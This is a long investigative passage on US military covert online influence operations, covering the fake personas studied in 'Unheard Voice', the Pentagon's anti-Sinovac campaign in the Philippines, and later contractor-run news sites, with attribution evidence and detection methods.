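About six months after Facebook quietly removed the Indian army's network, Meta and Twitter took down a set of personas from the United States. This time they gave much of the material to outside researchers at Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose study, *Unheard Voice* (2022), came out on 24 August. The researchers believed the personas formed the most extensive covert pro-Western operation yet analysed from open sources.

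Journalists soon linked the accounts to US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East and Central Asia. The evidence for this link is strong for one persona and much weaker for the rest.

### Two datasets and four groups

Twitter supplied 299,566 tweets that 146 accounts had posted between March 2012 and February 2022. The day before publication, it added another 24 accounts and 103,385 tweets, which the researchers could mention only in a footnote. Meta's material covered 2017 to July 2022 and came from 26 Instagram accounts and, on Facebook, 39 profiles, 16 Pages and two Groups. Neither company shared the technical side of its investigation, so the researchers could see what the accounts had posted and when, but not the evidence that had led the companies to remove them.

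Twitter's data included both overt and covert accounts. Some belonged to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a programme of foreign-language news websites that named the US military as their sponsor. The researchers classified each account as overt or covert by reading its profile, account data and samples of its posts, and looked for traces elsewhere on the internet if these were inconclusive. *U.S. Influence Operations* (DiResta and Perrino, 2022) describes a further set of accounts that were harder to classify, because their websites disclosed Central Command's sponsorship but their social media profiles often did not. Renée DiResta also co-authored the study of Twitter's data.

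The researchers then found 60,798 active followers of the covert Twitter accounts and mapped the 13,946 most closely connected to one another. About 45% of those were in Iranian communities, which had nearly equal numbers of government supporters (2,429) and opponents (2,415). Arabic-speaking communities, mostly Iraqi, made up 21% and Afghan ones 11%. About a fifth of the covert accounts had no followers in any of these communities. Central Asians did not appear on the map, probably because few of them use Twitter, so the researchers had to identify the campaign aimed at them from its content. They identified four groups in all, which they regarded as a series of campaigns rather than one operation.

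| Group | Twitter accounts | Facebook Pages | Facebook profiles | Instagram accounts | Main language | Typical disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Asia | 12 | 10 | 15 | 10 | Russian | News outlets and their staff |
| Iran | 21 | 2 | 5 | 6 | Persian | Ordinary Iranians, often women |
| Afghanistan | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Pashto | Individual Afghans |
| Middle East | 30 | 6 | 8 | 6 | Arabic | Iraqi activists and local Pages |

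The groups contain 69 of the 146 Twitter accounts. They also contain 18 Facebook Pages, two more than Meta said it had supplied, and the study does not explain the difference.

Most of the Iranian personas attacked their government for paying Hezbollah while Iranians went short of food. But four accounts posed as hardliners, mourning the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and calling a former president a traitor for being too moderate. The researchers couldn't work out what these accounts were for, though they noticed that the accounts never criticised the United States, which real hardliners would have done.

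The Afghan group was the smallest and the longest-running. It was busiest around the American agreement with the Taliban in February 2020 and before the US withdrawal in August 2021, after which its accounts gave advice to people trying to flee. In March 2022 one of them repeated an unverified claim that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. Its tweet linked to a video from a news site that names Central Command as its sponsor, and an article on a sister site quoted an Afghan official and a nurse making the same claim. The persona made it appear that an independent Afghan was spreading the claim too.

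### Ten newsrooms in Central Asia

The Central Asia group is the easiest to follow, because its accounts on Telegram and on the Russian networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki were still online when the researchers examined them. The operators created the group's accounts between June 2020 and March 2022. The group centred on ten sham news outlets, including Intergazeta, Stengazeta and Vostochnaya Pravda. Vostochnaya Pravda claimed to debunk myths and give readers "absolute facts" about the region.

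The operators then invented staff for the outlets. These personas supposedly lived in Europe and Central Asia, and the outlets' pages listed them as administrators. On Odnoklassniki, they posted the outlets' stories in groups such as Central Asia News and Fighters of Kyrgyzstan, where they would have looked like local people sharing stories from a real newspaper. Facebook's public page information located the administrators of four of the outlets' pages in France, and several personas had pictures of Paris on their profiles. Meta still gave the United States as the network's country of origin.

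Little of the journalism was original. Intergazeta copied Russian-language reports from the BBC and from Meduza, an independent Russian news site, sometimes crediting them and often changing the wording slightly. It assembled other articles from English sources and translated them too literally to sound like native Russian. One piece, about Russian disinformation in China, was almost certainly translated from the English version of a Ukrainian article published nine days earlier.

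The outlets also recycled each other's posts. The operators often waited hours or days between copies and changed the captions. Meta noticed that each outlet put its own logo on shared images. At least half of the group's accounts also posted about scenery and local culture. The operators took less care with official American material. Vostochnaya Pravda posted a word-for-word Russian translation of a bulletin from the US embassy in Tajikistan, with a link to a story by Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Several other supposedly unrelated outlets then shared the same excerpt from that story.

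The Pages' audiences were probably partly fake too. Some Pages gained up to several thousand followers in their first few weeks, although their posts often had fewer than ten likes. Between June and August 2021 the Pages lost followers overall. The researchers think the operators bought fake followers and Facebook later deleted those accounts. They had no record of a purchase and inferred this from changes in the follower counts, but it is hard to think of another explanation for the pattern.

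Before 2022, the group wrote mostly about Russia's actions in Syria and Africa, especially those of the Wagner mercenaries. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the group switched to warning Central Asians that they might be next, and its output reached almost 200 posts a day. It constantly praised American aid, and the Facebook data alone contains 384 mentions of the US Agency for International Development. The accounts also promoted at least four petitions and were often the first to share the links on Facebook. Two of the petitions asked Kazakhstan's government to ban Russian television channels. The researchers could not tell whether the operators had written the petitions. Four articles on Radio Liberty's Kazakh website carried one of the petitions. If the operators wrote that one, their material reached the readers of an openly funded American newsroom.

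### Faces pasted onto other people's bodies

Many of the personas had GAN-generated faces, as two accounts in the French network apparently did. Analysts can often recognise an unedited GAN face by its blurred background and by glitches around the ears, teeth and eyes. They can also lay it over other GAN portraits to see whether the eyes line up, as Graphika did with the faces from the French network.

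The operators of this network put generated faces on photographs of real people's bodies and placed the result against a third picture. Graphika had not seen this before in an influence operation. It called the images GAN collages and separated one into its parts to show how they worked.

A persona in the Middle East group used the same picture on Instagram and Twitter, showing a man in a suit holding a water bottle. The man seemed to float in front of the background, although the picture looked acceptable at first glance. The bottle reflected a strong light that appeared nowhere else in the scene, and the shadows on the man did not match those behind him. One arm had a ragged edge, as if someone had cut it out with an image editor. The face was sharper than the suit, and the background was blurrier than either.

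The analysts then searched the web for matching images. The operators had taken the body from an image in a 2012 blog post about business clothing and removed a company's web address. The background was a 2012 photograph of the University of Baghdad, presumably chosen to make the man look like a local. The analysts found no source for the face. They cropped the picture to centre the face and overlaid four randomly generated GAN portraits, and the eyes lined up almost exactly.

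This evidence is weaker than it would be for an unaltered portrait because the operators had moved and resized the face and the archived copy was small. The analysts had to restore the alignment before they could test it, so Graphika called the face "likely" GAN-generated. It also noted that the same operators had used such faces elsewhere. A fake Facebook account in the network used the same collage, with a filter that made it look like a drawing, which shows that the two accounts were connected.

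A collage can get past quick checks because a search for the whole picture may find nothing, and the usual test for generated faces is designed for unedited images. Making one takes time and some skill. In 2022, Graphika judged the method too laborious for a large operation but expected it to spread as free editing tools improved.

### The first second of the minute

The operators were careless about timing. Posts in the Afghan and Central Asian groups typically appeared about 15 or 30 minutes apart. Accounts in those two groups and the Middle East group posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute.

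A person who presses a button has no reason to prefer one second to another. If every second is equally likely, one post has a 1 in 60 chance of landing in the first. Two independent posts both land there with a probability of 1/60 × 1/60, or 1 in 3,600. For 20 posts the probability is

(1/60)²⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻³⁶,

or about 1 in 370 billion trillion trillion. 

The accounts did not always post in the first second of a minute. But if posting times were random, the chance of at least 18 out of 20 posts falling in that second would still be only about 1 in 5 × 10²⁹.

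The calculation assumes that people's posts fall evenly across the 60 seconds of a minute and that the posts are independent. *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* (2018) also makes the first assumption and scores accounts by how far they depart from it. The posts here were almost certainly not independent. If someone sets a program to publish on the minute, that one decision puts all 20 posts in the first second. The tiny probability therefore rules out people posting by hand at random moments, but it is not the probability that the accounts were innocent.

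Scheduling software is the obvious explanation for the posting pattern. *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (2021) lists job schedulers, which start tasks at set times, among the causes of unnatural posting patterns. Newspapers and shops use them too, so the pattern alone does not show deception or prove that two accounts have the same operator. It is evidence against these accounts because they claimed to be private individuals and also posted the same videos and captions within minutes of each other.

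The posting times are harder to interpret. All four groups were usually busiest between 12:00 and 18:00 GMT. Meta said that the network posted mainly during business hours on the US east coast and not during working hours in the countries it targeted. But 12:00 to 18:00 GMT is also the British working afternoon, and it is late afternoon and evening in Baghdad, Tehran and Kabul, a good time to reach people there. Operators can also schedule posts in advance, so the hours are at best mild support for an American origin.

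### Hardly any audience

The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, so more than half of the tweets got no likes and at least 97% got no retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts and Pages had more than 1,000 followers. Four Telegram channels linked to the Iranian group had 1, 4, 48 and 57 subscribers.

On Meta's services, about 22,000 accounts followed the Pages and 12,000 followed the Instagram accounts. The operators spent about $2,500 on advertising. The Pages had more followers than the French network's 4,700, but about a tenth of the Philippine network's 209,000, and some of them were probably bought.

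A few posts did attract attention. Videos from two of the sham outlets in Central Asia drew hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook. One covered Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols and showed a man who had to remove a sign supporting the Russian army from his car. The other, a television clip about an Uzbek farmer who grew apricots and watermelons in the desert, had no political message. An Iranian Page with 642 followers got 1,336 likes for pictures comparing women's lives before and after the Taliban and the Islamic Revolution. The Russian state outlet Sputnik embedded an Instagram post by Dariche News, one of the Iranian group's fake outlets, in an article.

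The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military. This is some evidence that such messages don't need a disguise, but the comparison isn't fair because the open accounts came from an older programme and may have had more time and money to build an audience. DiResta and Perrino concluded only that the open activity seemed to do slightly better. They described the fake personas as flimsy and without clear strategic value.

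### From a country to the US military

In August 2022, neither Twitter nor Meta named an organisation behind the personas. Twitter presumed that the accounts came from the United States and Great Britain, whereas Meta named only the United States. The researchers described the origin of the covert campaigns as unclear. The web summary of their work, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022), gave the origin as "likely" the United States.

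In September the Washington Post reported that Facebook and Twitter had previously contacted the Pentagon about fake accounts they believed to be the military's. Two anonymous officials told the Post that Central Command was among the commands facing scrutiny. AFP's *Is the Pentagon using Twitter for disinformation?* (2022) reported that Pat Ryder, the Pentagon's spokesman, would neither confirm nor deny that the military was behind the accounts and warned against assuming that it was. He did confirm a review of military information support operations (MISO), the military's name for psychological operations aimed at foreign audiences.

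Meta went further on 22 November, announcing that its investigation had found links to "individuals associated with the US military", although the operators had tried to hide who they were (Meta, 2022). Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) repeats the phrase and names no command, unit or contractor. Meta did not explain what it had learned since August. It had already found and removed the network before giving researchers the data for the August study, so The Record's *Facebook attributes fake social media campaign targeting Middle East to US military* is wrong to say that the study prompted Meta's investigation. The Pentagon told The Record that it knew of Meta's report and had no further comment.

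The phrase has the same limits as Facebook's statement about the French network. But it shows that Meta was willing to publish a finding about its own country's armed forces, in the same year that it left the Indian army's network out of its reports.

### What ties the personas to Central Command

The most common but weakest evidence tying the personas to Central Command is that personas in several groups shared articles from websites that name it as their sponsor. One Twitter account, supposedly run by an Iranian in "Cambridge", linked to two such sites 51 times in 2020 and 2021. Apart from one petition, Stengazeta's page of recommended links led only to a third such site. But anyone can share a public link, so an enthusiast or another agency might have done the same. DiResta and Perrino wrote that they could not make a strong connection between the open Central Command material and the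 covert accounts, and had no evidence that the same people ran both.

The targeted countries also suggest Central Command's involvement. Nine of the twelve on Meta's list are in the command's area of responsibility; Algeria, Somalia and Russia are not. The list would fit an intelligence agency or a contractor interested in the same region equally well.

The best evidence concerns a persona whose Arabic name means "Discoverer". When Twitter suspended its account, the profile had a GAN-generated face and promised to serve Iraqis and Arabs. A Facebook Page with the same name and face posed as an Iraqi man. But archived copies show that before May 2021 the Twitter account had a different picture, gave its location as Florida, where Central Command has its headquarters, and described itself as belonging to Central Command. On its own, this was only a profile claim that anybody could have typed.

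Internal Twitter documents later supported the claim. In late 2022 the company's new owner, Elon Musk, let selected journalists request internal records. Fang's *How Twitter Aided the Pentagon's Covert Online Propaganda Campaign* describes a July 2017 email in which an official working with Central Command asked Twitter to exempt a list of Arabic-language accounts from its spam filters. The official wrote that "we use" the accounts "to amplify certain messages" and promised that they would all disclose their government connection. The attached spreadsheet listed 52 accounts, including Discoverer's. Twitter granted the exemption the same day. Several accounts on the list later deleted the disclosure and posed as ordinary users.

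Central Command claimed the Discoverer account as its own in 2017, and the account later became a persona with no sign of a change of owner. This is strong evidence that Central Command ran Discoverer, and good evidence that it ran the Facebook and Instagram accounts that used the same face. It doesn't by itself show that Central Command ran the others. Fang matched only this one account to the study, which he wrongly described as covering thousands of accounts. Twitter's lawyer ran the searches for him, and those searches may have missed relevant records. The 2017 list cannot include any accounts from the Central Asia group, whose operators created their first account three years later.

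Fang also found emails from 2020 in which Twitter's executives discussed fake accounts with the Pentagon's lawyers. One Twitter lawyer thought the military had used "poor tradecraft" in setting them up. The emails make it more likely that the Defense Department ran personas on a larger scale. But they generally refer to the department as a whole, and the ones Fang published do not show how many of the accounts discussed were also in the 2022 study.

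Taken with Meta's attribution, this makes Central Command the most plausible sponsor of much of the Middle East group, and a reasonable guess for the other three. Nobody has publicly established which unit ran the personas, who approved them, or whether all four groups answered to the same people. Contractors may have done much of the work. DiResta (2026), in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, called the operations "linked to the Pentagon" but wrote that the researchers had never been able to determine which contractors ran what. Britain's role is equally unclear. Twitter named Great Britain as a presumptive origin, and the operators paid for some of their Facebook advertising in pounds, but neither company said who in Britain was involved.

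## The Pentagon campaign against China's Covid vaccine

On 14 June 2024, Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman revealed in Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* that the US military had also run accounts posing as Filipinos. From the spring of 2020 until about the middle of 2021, soldiers and contractors used fake local personas to turn people in developing countries against Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. Central Command ran part of the campaign, but the part that caused the most anger targeted the Philippines, a US treaty ally outside Central Command's region.

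### From face masks to pork gelatin

The Philippine accounts used the slogan #Chinaangvirus, Tagalog for "China is the virus". A typical tweet from July 2020 warned against trusting China because the virus and the vaccine both came from there. Its image showed a syringe beside a Chinese flag and a chart of soaring infections. Other posts called Chinese masks and protective equipment fake, or suggested that the vaccine might be rat poison. One showed President Duterte offering China more islands in return for priority access to the vaccine.

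The Chinese company Sinovac made the first vaccine available to Filipinos, but it did not reach the country until March 2021, so the early tweets attacked a product that was still in trials. The military's accounts went much further than calling it untested, which would have been a fair criticism in 2020. Later, it would have been fair to say that the vaccine was less effective than Pfizer's and Moderna's, though the World Health Organization approved all three.

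By the summer of 2020, senior officers at Central Command had launched their own version of the campaign for the Middle East and Central Asia, three former military officials told Reuters. It mainly claimed that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and that Islamic law therefore forbade them. Sinovac has said it uses no pig products, and many Islamic authorities held that Muslims could take even a vaccine containing pork gelatin because it saved lives. One Russian-language image showed a Chinese flag hiding pigs from Muslims waiting for injections. Another post claimed that Chinese vaccines had put people in Turkmenistan in intensive care. An Arabic post praised American aid and called Russia's vaccine ineffective.

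Some of these posts date from April 2021. By then people were deciding whether to take the vaccine, so the posts could have affected those decisions directly.

### Two sets of accounts

Reuters interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors, analysts and academics. It found at least 300 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that matched descriptions from former officials who knew the Philippine operation. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020. A briefing note for a later hearing, the Senate of the Philippines' *Public Hearing of the Committee on Foreign Relations* (2024), gives the date as spring, which appears to be a mistake.

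X removed the accounts when the reporters asked about them. It had concluded from their activity patterns and internal data that they belonged to a coordinated bot campaign. This is good evidence that the accounts were fake and worked together, but Reuters does not report that X linked these 300 accounts to the US military. That link depends on the officials' descriptions. Anyone can use a public slogan, so some of the accounts may have had another operator.

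The evidence for Central Command's part comes from an internal X document that Reuters saw. In it, X identified more than 150 fake accounts that Central Command and its contractors ran from Tampa, Florida, based on browser data and IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Reuters published neither the document nor a list of the accounts, so outsiders can't check the finding or tell whether the two sets of accounts overlap.

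It is not known whether any of the 300 Philippine accounts had generated faces. Reuters says only that the operators meant the accounts to resemble real people, and does not discuss where the profile pictures came from. Some of the personas that Meta and Twitter removed in 2022 had GAN-generated faces, but those were different accounts, so they are weak evidence about the Philippine ones. The operators could have made the posts that Reuters reproduced without a generative model.

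### Who wanted it and who objected

In March 2020 Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American service member had brought the virus to Wuhan. According to a US Justice Department complaint, Chinese intelligence operatives then used fake accounts to spread a related story about a US Army laboratory. China was also offering medical supplies, and later vaccines, to poorer countries, while the United States put its own citizens first. In a July 2020 speech, Philippine President Rodrigo Duterte said he had pleaded with China's leader, Xi Jinping, for early access to a vaccine, and that the Philippines would no longer challenge China in the South China Sea.

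Three former Pentagon officials told Reuters that Jonathan Braga, the general who led US special operations forces in the Pacific, had been pressing Washington to hit back. In the spring of 2020 he turned to the military's psychological operations centre at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," said a senior officer involved in the programme, who added that the planners had not considered public health. Another officer said that the United States had done a poor job of sharing its vaccines, so it could only disparage China's.

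At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected to the campaign. In video calls with the Pentagon, they argued that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. One told Reuters that the United States had been stooping lower than the Chinese. Another recalled asking whether the operation was worth the risk when relations with Manila were already fragile. The military had previously needed embassy officials' approval for such operations in peacetime, but a secret order that Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed in 2019 let commanders proceed without it.

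The Pentagon overrode the diplomats, but the public evidence does not show who made the final decision. Esper's order made the campaign possible but does not prove that he approved it, and he declined to comment.

The main contractor was General Dynamics IT. A person with direct knowledge of a later Pentagon audit told Reuters that the audit faulted the company for doing too little to hide the accounts' origin. The audit also found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. The second finding matters more because it leaves unclear how closely any officer supervised what the accounts posted.

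### Facebook's warnings

Facebook's staff easily identified the military's fake accounts. In the summer of 2020 the company told the Pentagon that the accounts broke its rules on false identities and Covid misinformation, according to three former US officials and another person familiar with the matter. The military replied that it was using many of them for counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave them alone. It also promised to stop posting about Covid. Some of the accounts stayed up, and the anti-vaccine posts continued into 2021.

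Shortly after President Joe Biden took office, Facebook officials brought their complaint to the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. A senior administration official told Reuters that the posts about pigs had come as a shock. By the spring, the council had ordered the military to stop all anti-vaccine messaging. Some anti-vaccine posts still appeared through April, and other deceptive posts about Covid continued into the summer. The reporters could not establish why.

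Six senior diplomats failed to prevent the campaign. A social media company got it stopped, but only on its second attempt and under a new president. The military began an internal review in late 2021. A senior defence official said the review also found social and political messaging far removed from any acceptable military aim, but gave no details.

### What the Pentagon admitted to Manila

The Pentagon did not deny the story when it came out. *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* (2024) quotes Pentagon spokeswoman Lisa Lawrence, who called the process behind the military's information operations "deliberate, methodical, and comprehensive". She said the military used social media to counter malign influence, and that China had falsely blamed the United States for the pandemic. An unnamed senior defence official went further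 and acknowledged secret propaganda against China's vaccine in the developing world.

Within a week, Senator Imee Marcos and Representative France Castro each filed a resolution calling for an inquiry, according to Interaksyon's *Lawmakers push for probe into Pentagon's anti-vax propaganda operation* (2024). Marcos chairs the Senate's foreign relations committee and is the sister of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. At her committee's hearing on 25 June, she called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical". The committee wanted to know whether the campaign had broken international law and what legal remedies the Philippines had.

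The government's ministers were much more cautious. A foreign affairs official testified that the US embassy had referred the department to the Pentagon, which had supplied only Lawrence's public statement. In *DFA waiting for US gov't to confirm or deny alleged anti-vax ops*, Rocamora (2024) reported that the defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, said it was up to whoever made the allegation to prove it, because the statement neither confirmed nor denied the story. Ministers had a reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington. Eight days before the hearing, which also covered the clash, Chinese coast guard personnel had boarded Philippine boats at a disputed shoal and a Filipino had reportedly lost a finger. A column in The Manila Times (2024) later asked why witnesses whom Marcos had requested stayed away from her hearings.

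The fullest admission came in an unreleased document between the two governments, dated the day of the hearing. Harry Roque, once Duterte's spokesman, described it in a podcast in July, and Reuters then reviewed it and verified its contents with a source. *U.S. told Philippines it made 'missteps' in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024), the Reuters follow-up carried by Interaksyon, reports that the Pentagon told Manila it had questioned the safety and efficacy of Sinovac's vaccine to Philippine audiences. The Pentagon conceded "missteps", and said that it had stopped posting about Covid vaccines and the origins of the virus in August 2021 and had since improved oversight.

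A Pentagon spokesman, Pete Nguyen, then said that an initial review had found the US military "not responsible" for the troubling Philippine posts in the original story, but he would not say whether contractors or other partners had handled the accounts. The Pentagon has therefore admitted to a campaign against Sinovac in the Philippines, but not to running any particular account. If contractors ran the accounts, Nguyen's statement could be both literally true and misleading. Alternatively, some of the 300 accounts the reporters identified may have belonged to someone else.

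### The unmeasured effect on vaccination

In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a government target of 70 million. Covid had killed almost 24,000 Filipinos by then, and Duterte threatened to jail people who refused vaccination. Fulcrum's *The Pentagon's Disinformation War* argues that the American campaign "likely exacerbated" the country's difficulties with vaccination. That is plausible, but it is inferred from the campaign's aim and the low vaccination rate. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them.

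Filipinos had other reasons to hesitate. A scare over Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine the government introduced in 2016, had already made many of them wary of vaccines in general (Daily Tribune, *DoH pressed to counteract vax disinformation*, 2024). Many also distrusted China because of its conduct in the South China Sea. Supply also limited vaccination, since the Philippines made no Covid vaccines and American ones became widely available there only in early 2022. By April 2022 about 67 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, so most of those not fully vaccinated in June 2021 did not refuse permanently.

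The timing of deaths does not settle the question either. *Imee Alarmed At COVID-19 Deaths After Expose On Pentagon Smear Campaign* (Nadica, 2024), a news report copied to an internet forum, gives figures that the health undersecretary, Rosario Vergeire, presented at the hearing: 12,689 deaths in the second quarter of 2021, 21,424 in the third and 7,878 in the fourth. Marcos pointed out that this was the period of the campaign. Vergeire attributed the peak to the Delta variant, which would have killed many people even without American propaganda. Marcos acknowledged that nobody knew whether the deaths were a direct result of the campaign, according to Inquirer's *PH reaches out to shed light on US' alleged anti-vax campaign*.

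An estimate would have to multiply three quantities:

extra deaths = people reached × share who refused or delayed vaccination because of the posts × added risk of death from going without it

None of the three is known, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. The military's fake accounts together had tens of thousands of followers. Suppose there were 50,000, all real Filipinos who stayed unvaccinated because of the posts. By Vergeire's figures, about 42,000 of 114 million Filipinos died of Covid between April and December 2021, or 3.7 in every 10,000. At that rate, about 18 of the 50,000 would have died. Unvaccinated people faced a higher risk than average, and official counts miss some deaths, but even five times that rate gives fewer than 100 deaths.

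The harm could have been greater than calculated here. People who followed none of the accounts may have seen the posts through shares and screenshots, and doubts about one vaccine can spread to others. The calculation also leaves out Central Asia and the Middle East. But by this calculation, the posts could have caused thousands of deaths only if they reached far more people than the accounts' followers.

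Better estimates would need data that the platforms hold or once held. Viewing logs from X and Meta could show how many real users in the Philippines saw each post on X, Facebook and Instagram, and when. Health authorities would also have to supply vaccination counts by date, place and brand, along with local stock levels, to distinguish people who refused a dose from people who had none available. Repeated surveys that began before the summer of 2020 could show whether willingness to be vaccinated fell, and for which brands.

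Researchers would then have to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who did not. A simple comparison would mislead, because Filipinos who already distrusted China were probably more likely to follow such accounts. They would do better to track how the same people's views changed, or to find cases where exposure varied by accident, for example because a platform had temporarily suspended some of the accounts. To estimate how many deaths the posts caused, they would also need to know infection rates, how long people delayed vaccination and how well the vaccine protected against Delta.

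In its notes, the Senate committee asked how many people had received Sinovac's vaccine and other brands, and whether the propaganda had changed those numbers. Vaccination totals cannot show the propaganda's effect without data on who saw the posts. Health officials had little reason to collect such data at the time. Vergeire told the committee that they had noticed the disinformation but thought it was "random", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines seeking U.S. clarification on anti-vax propaganda operation* (2024).

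### Missing from the takedown record

The Philippine accounts appear in no known takedown report. X removed them about three years after the campaign ended, only because journalists asked about them, and is not known to have released a report or any data. The Philippines was not among the twelve countries that Meta listed as targets of the US network it removed in 2022, and none of the four groups in the Graphika and Stanford study of that network targeted Filipinos. At least 300 Philippine accounts are missing from the record, more than twice the 146 Twitter accounts that the study analysed.

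According to Reuters, the 2022 study had flagged "some of the same accounts" that the campaign used in the Middle East and Central Asia. This strengthens the case that Central Command ran other 2022 personas besides Discoverer, though without a list of the accounts nobody can say how many. The Washington Post reported in September 2022 that the military had used fake accounts to rebut China's story about the origin of the virus. The anti-vaccine campaign remained secret for almost two more years.

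In September 2020, Facebook publicly removed the pages linked to the Philippine military and police. In the same months, it complained privately to the Pentagon about the American accounts and left some of them up at the US military's request. Filipinos therefore learned of their own army's pages in 2020 but didn't learn of the American accounts until 2024, after former officials talked to reporters. Takedown reports published in between gave no sign that the US military was posing as Filipinos, even though Facebook had known about the US military's fake accounts since the summer of 2020, when the Philippine campaign expanded.

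## What the Pentagon did after 2022

The personas that Meta and Twitter removed in 2022 had almost no audience, and their exposure embarrassed the Pentagon. In May 2026 DiResta, who had helped write the study of those personas, described a newer American effort that seems to make little use of fake personas. It consists of seven news-style websites that reach foreign readers through paid advertising and mention their US government funding only in small print.

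DiResta began investigating when the reporter Sam Biddle asked her to comment on two of the sites, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News. Biddle had described them in April in *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026), published by The Intercept. DiResta searched for sites built the same way and found five more.

| Site | Main languages | Main subjects | Shares a Google tag container with an older military site | Active ads on Meta, May 2026 |
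|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Fassel | Arabic | Iran, the Houthis, Hamas, Gaza | No | Yes |
| Pishtaz News | Farsi | Iran's army, economy and repression | Yes | Yes |
| Entorno Diario (closed) | Spanish, English | China's role in Latin America | No | No |
| Kontur Novosti | Russian | Criticism of the Kremlin, support for Ukraine | Yes | Yes |
| GlobalWatch | Several, including Ukrainian, Tagalog and Korean | Defence | No | Yes |
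| BlueShift News | English | Space | Yes | Yes |
| Focus News | Several, for the Indo-Pacific | Regional security, China | Yes | No |

The list is probably incomplete. The sites' code numbers them from one to nine, and nobody has identified the second or the fifth.

### A programme that outlived its budget

The sites grew out of the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, which US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) planned in 2008. The Register (2009) quoted the specification, under which a contractor would build and run between two and twelve "influence websites" for the war on terror. SOCOM chose General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), which was later the main contractor for the campaign against China's vaccine. The award notice, *TRWI (Trans Regional Web Initiative)* (2009), values the first year at $10,116,177. GDIT launched ten sites, hired local freelancers to write for them and named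 the US military as the sponsor.

In April 2013 Congress's audit office reported that the sites were poorly coordinated with other military and government work, according to Nextgov's *Army extends General Dynamics IT work on African news websites* (2014). Congress then used the defence act for 2014 to bar the Pentagon from spending money on the programme, except for $2 million to wind it down or transfer parts of it. Eurasianet concluded that the Pentagon's propaganda outlet in Central Asia appeared to be shutting down.

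The websites survived because the Pentagon read Congress's ban narrowly. Lumpkin (2014) told the armed forces in a memo of 27 February, *Guidance on Geographic Combatant Command Online Influence Activities*, that SOCOM had to end its centrally funded programme but that Congress had not forbidden psychological operations on the internet. The regional commands could keep the websites' names and addresses if they ran and funded the sites themselves and concentrated on operational and tactical goals.

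The two African sites lasted another year. The Army extended GDIT's work on them, and they went offline around 10 February 2015, as Nextgov's *DOD shutters two 'influence' websites covering Africa* (2015) reported. The sites for the Persian Gulf and Central Asia stayed up. Later, Al-Shorfa became Al-Mashareq, and Central Asia Online split into Caravanserai, Salaam Times and Pakistan Forward. These sites still named Central Command as their sponsor, though usually only on an "About" page. The fake personas of 2022 had shared articles from them, among other sites.

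After the 2022 study came out, the surviving sites dropped Central Command's name from their notices and disclosed only that the US government's budget funded them, according to archived copies. Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, which began publishing in 2023, use identical wording. Their Instagram accounts carry no notice, although Meta's rules require labels on state media.

Officials class such sites as overt because a reader can find out who pays for them. Roy Revie, a doctoral student at the University of Bath who studied the original network in 2015, thought that label too generous and argued that the sites used journalism as camouflage, The Intercept recounts. Few people open an "About" page, so the Pentagon could claim to be transparent while leaving readers to find the sponsor themselves.

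### How the code and the advertisements connect the sites

Any visitor can see some of the evidence. Articles on Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News end with the same thumbs-up or thumbs-down poll as those on the older military sites. Their web addresses follow the same pattern as those of Salaam Times, and all three sites show the same picture when a link is broken. The layout and legal wording closely match those of CENTCOM Citadel, whose homepage says the Pentagon sponsors it. An imitator could have copied all of these features, or two unrelated clients could have hired the same web designer.

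DiResta then looked at the code behind the pages. All seven sites have "gc" and a number in their web addresses, and their pages contain matching version labels, such as gc1_2.7.0 on one site and gc3_2.7.0 on another. Software developers use such labels to keep track of several copies of one product. The labels are good evidence that a single team maintains the seven sites, but they don't identify the team.

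A Google tag container connects the new sites to the old ones. The container is a bundle of small programs that count visitors or measure whether an advertisement worked. Its owner manages it from a Google account, and every page that uses it contains its identification number. DiResta found the same number on four of the new sites and on Al-Mashareq, which had named Central Command as its sponsor. A stranger would have little reason to copy the number, because doing so would let the container's owner run code on the stranger's pages. The most likely explanation is that the same people administer all five sites. The shared code ties the other three new sites to the group.

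Google's public, searchable archive of advertisements shows which verified advertiser placed each one. It lists GDIT as the advertiser for all seven sites and for CENTCOM Citadel. DiResta described these advertisements as current, but Entorno Diario had already gone offline, so the archive may have been showing older advertisements for that site.

This shows that the company that ran the original programme also promotes the new sites. It doesn't prove that GDIT's staff choose the stories, or show which command gives the orders. DiResta could not identify the contract or the people who approve the work. In most influence-for-hire cases the contractor is known and the client is hidden, but these sites disclose their US government funding, and it is the office between the government and the contractor that remains unidentified.

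Central Command seems the most likely operator of Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News. Pishtaz News follows only Central Command's Farsi account on Instagram, and Al-Fassel's posts on X are often tagged in Lutz, Florida, near the command's headquarters. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon cyber policy adviser now at the Atlantic Council, told The Intercept he thought Central Command was most likely behind the two sites. Neither the command nor the Defense Department replied to Biddle's questions. But Central Command is not responsible for Colombia, Ukraine or Korea, so GDIT may be working for several commands.

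### Buying an audience

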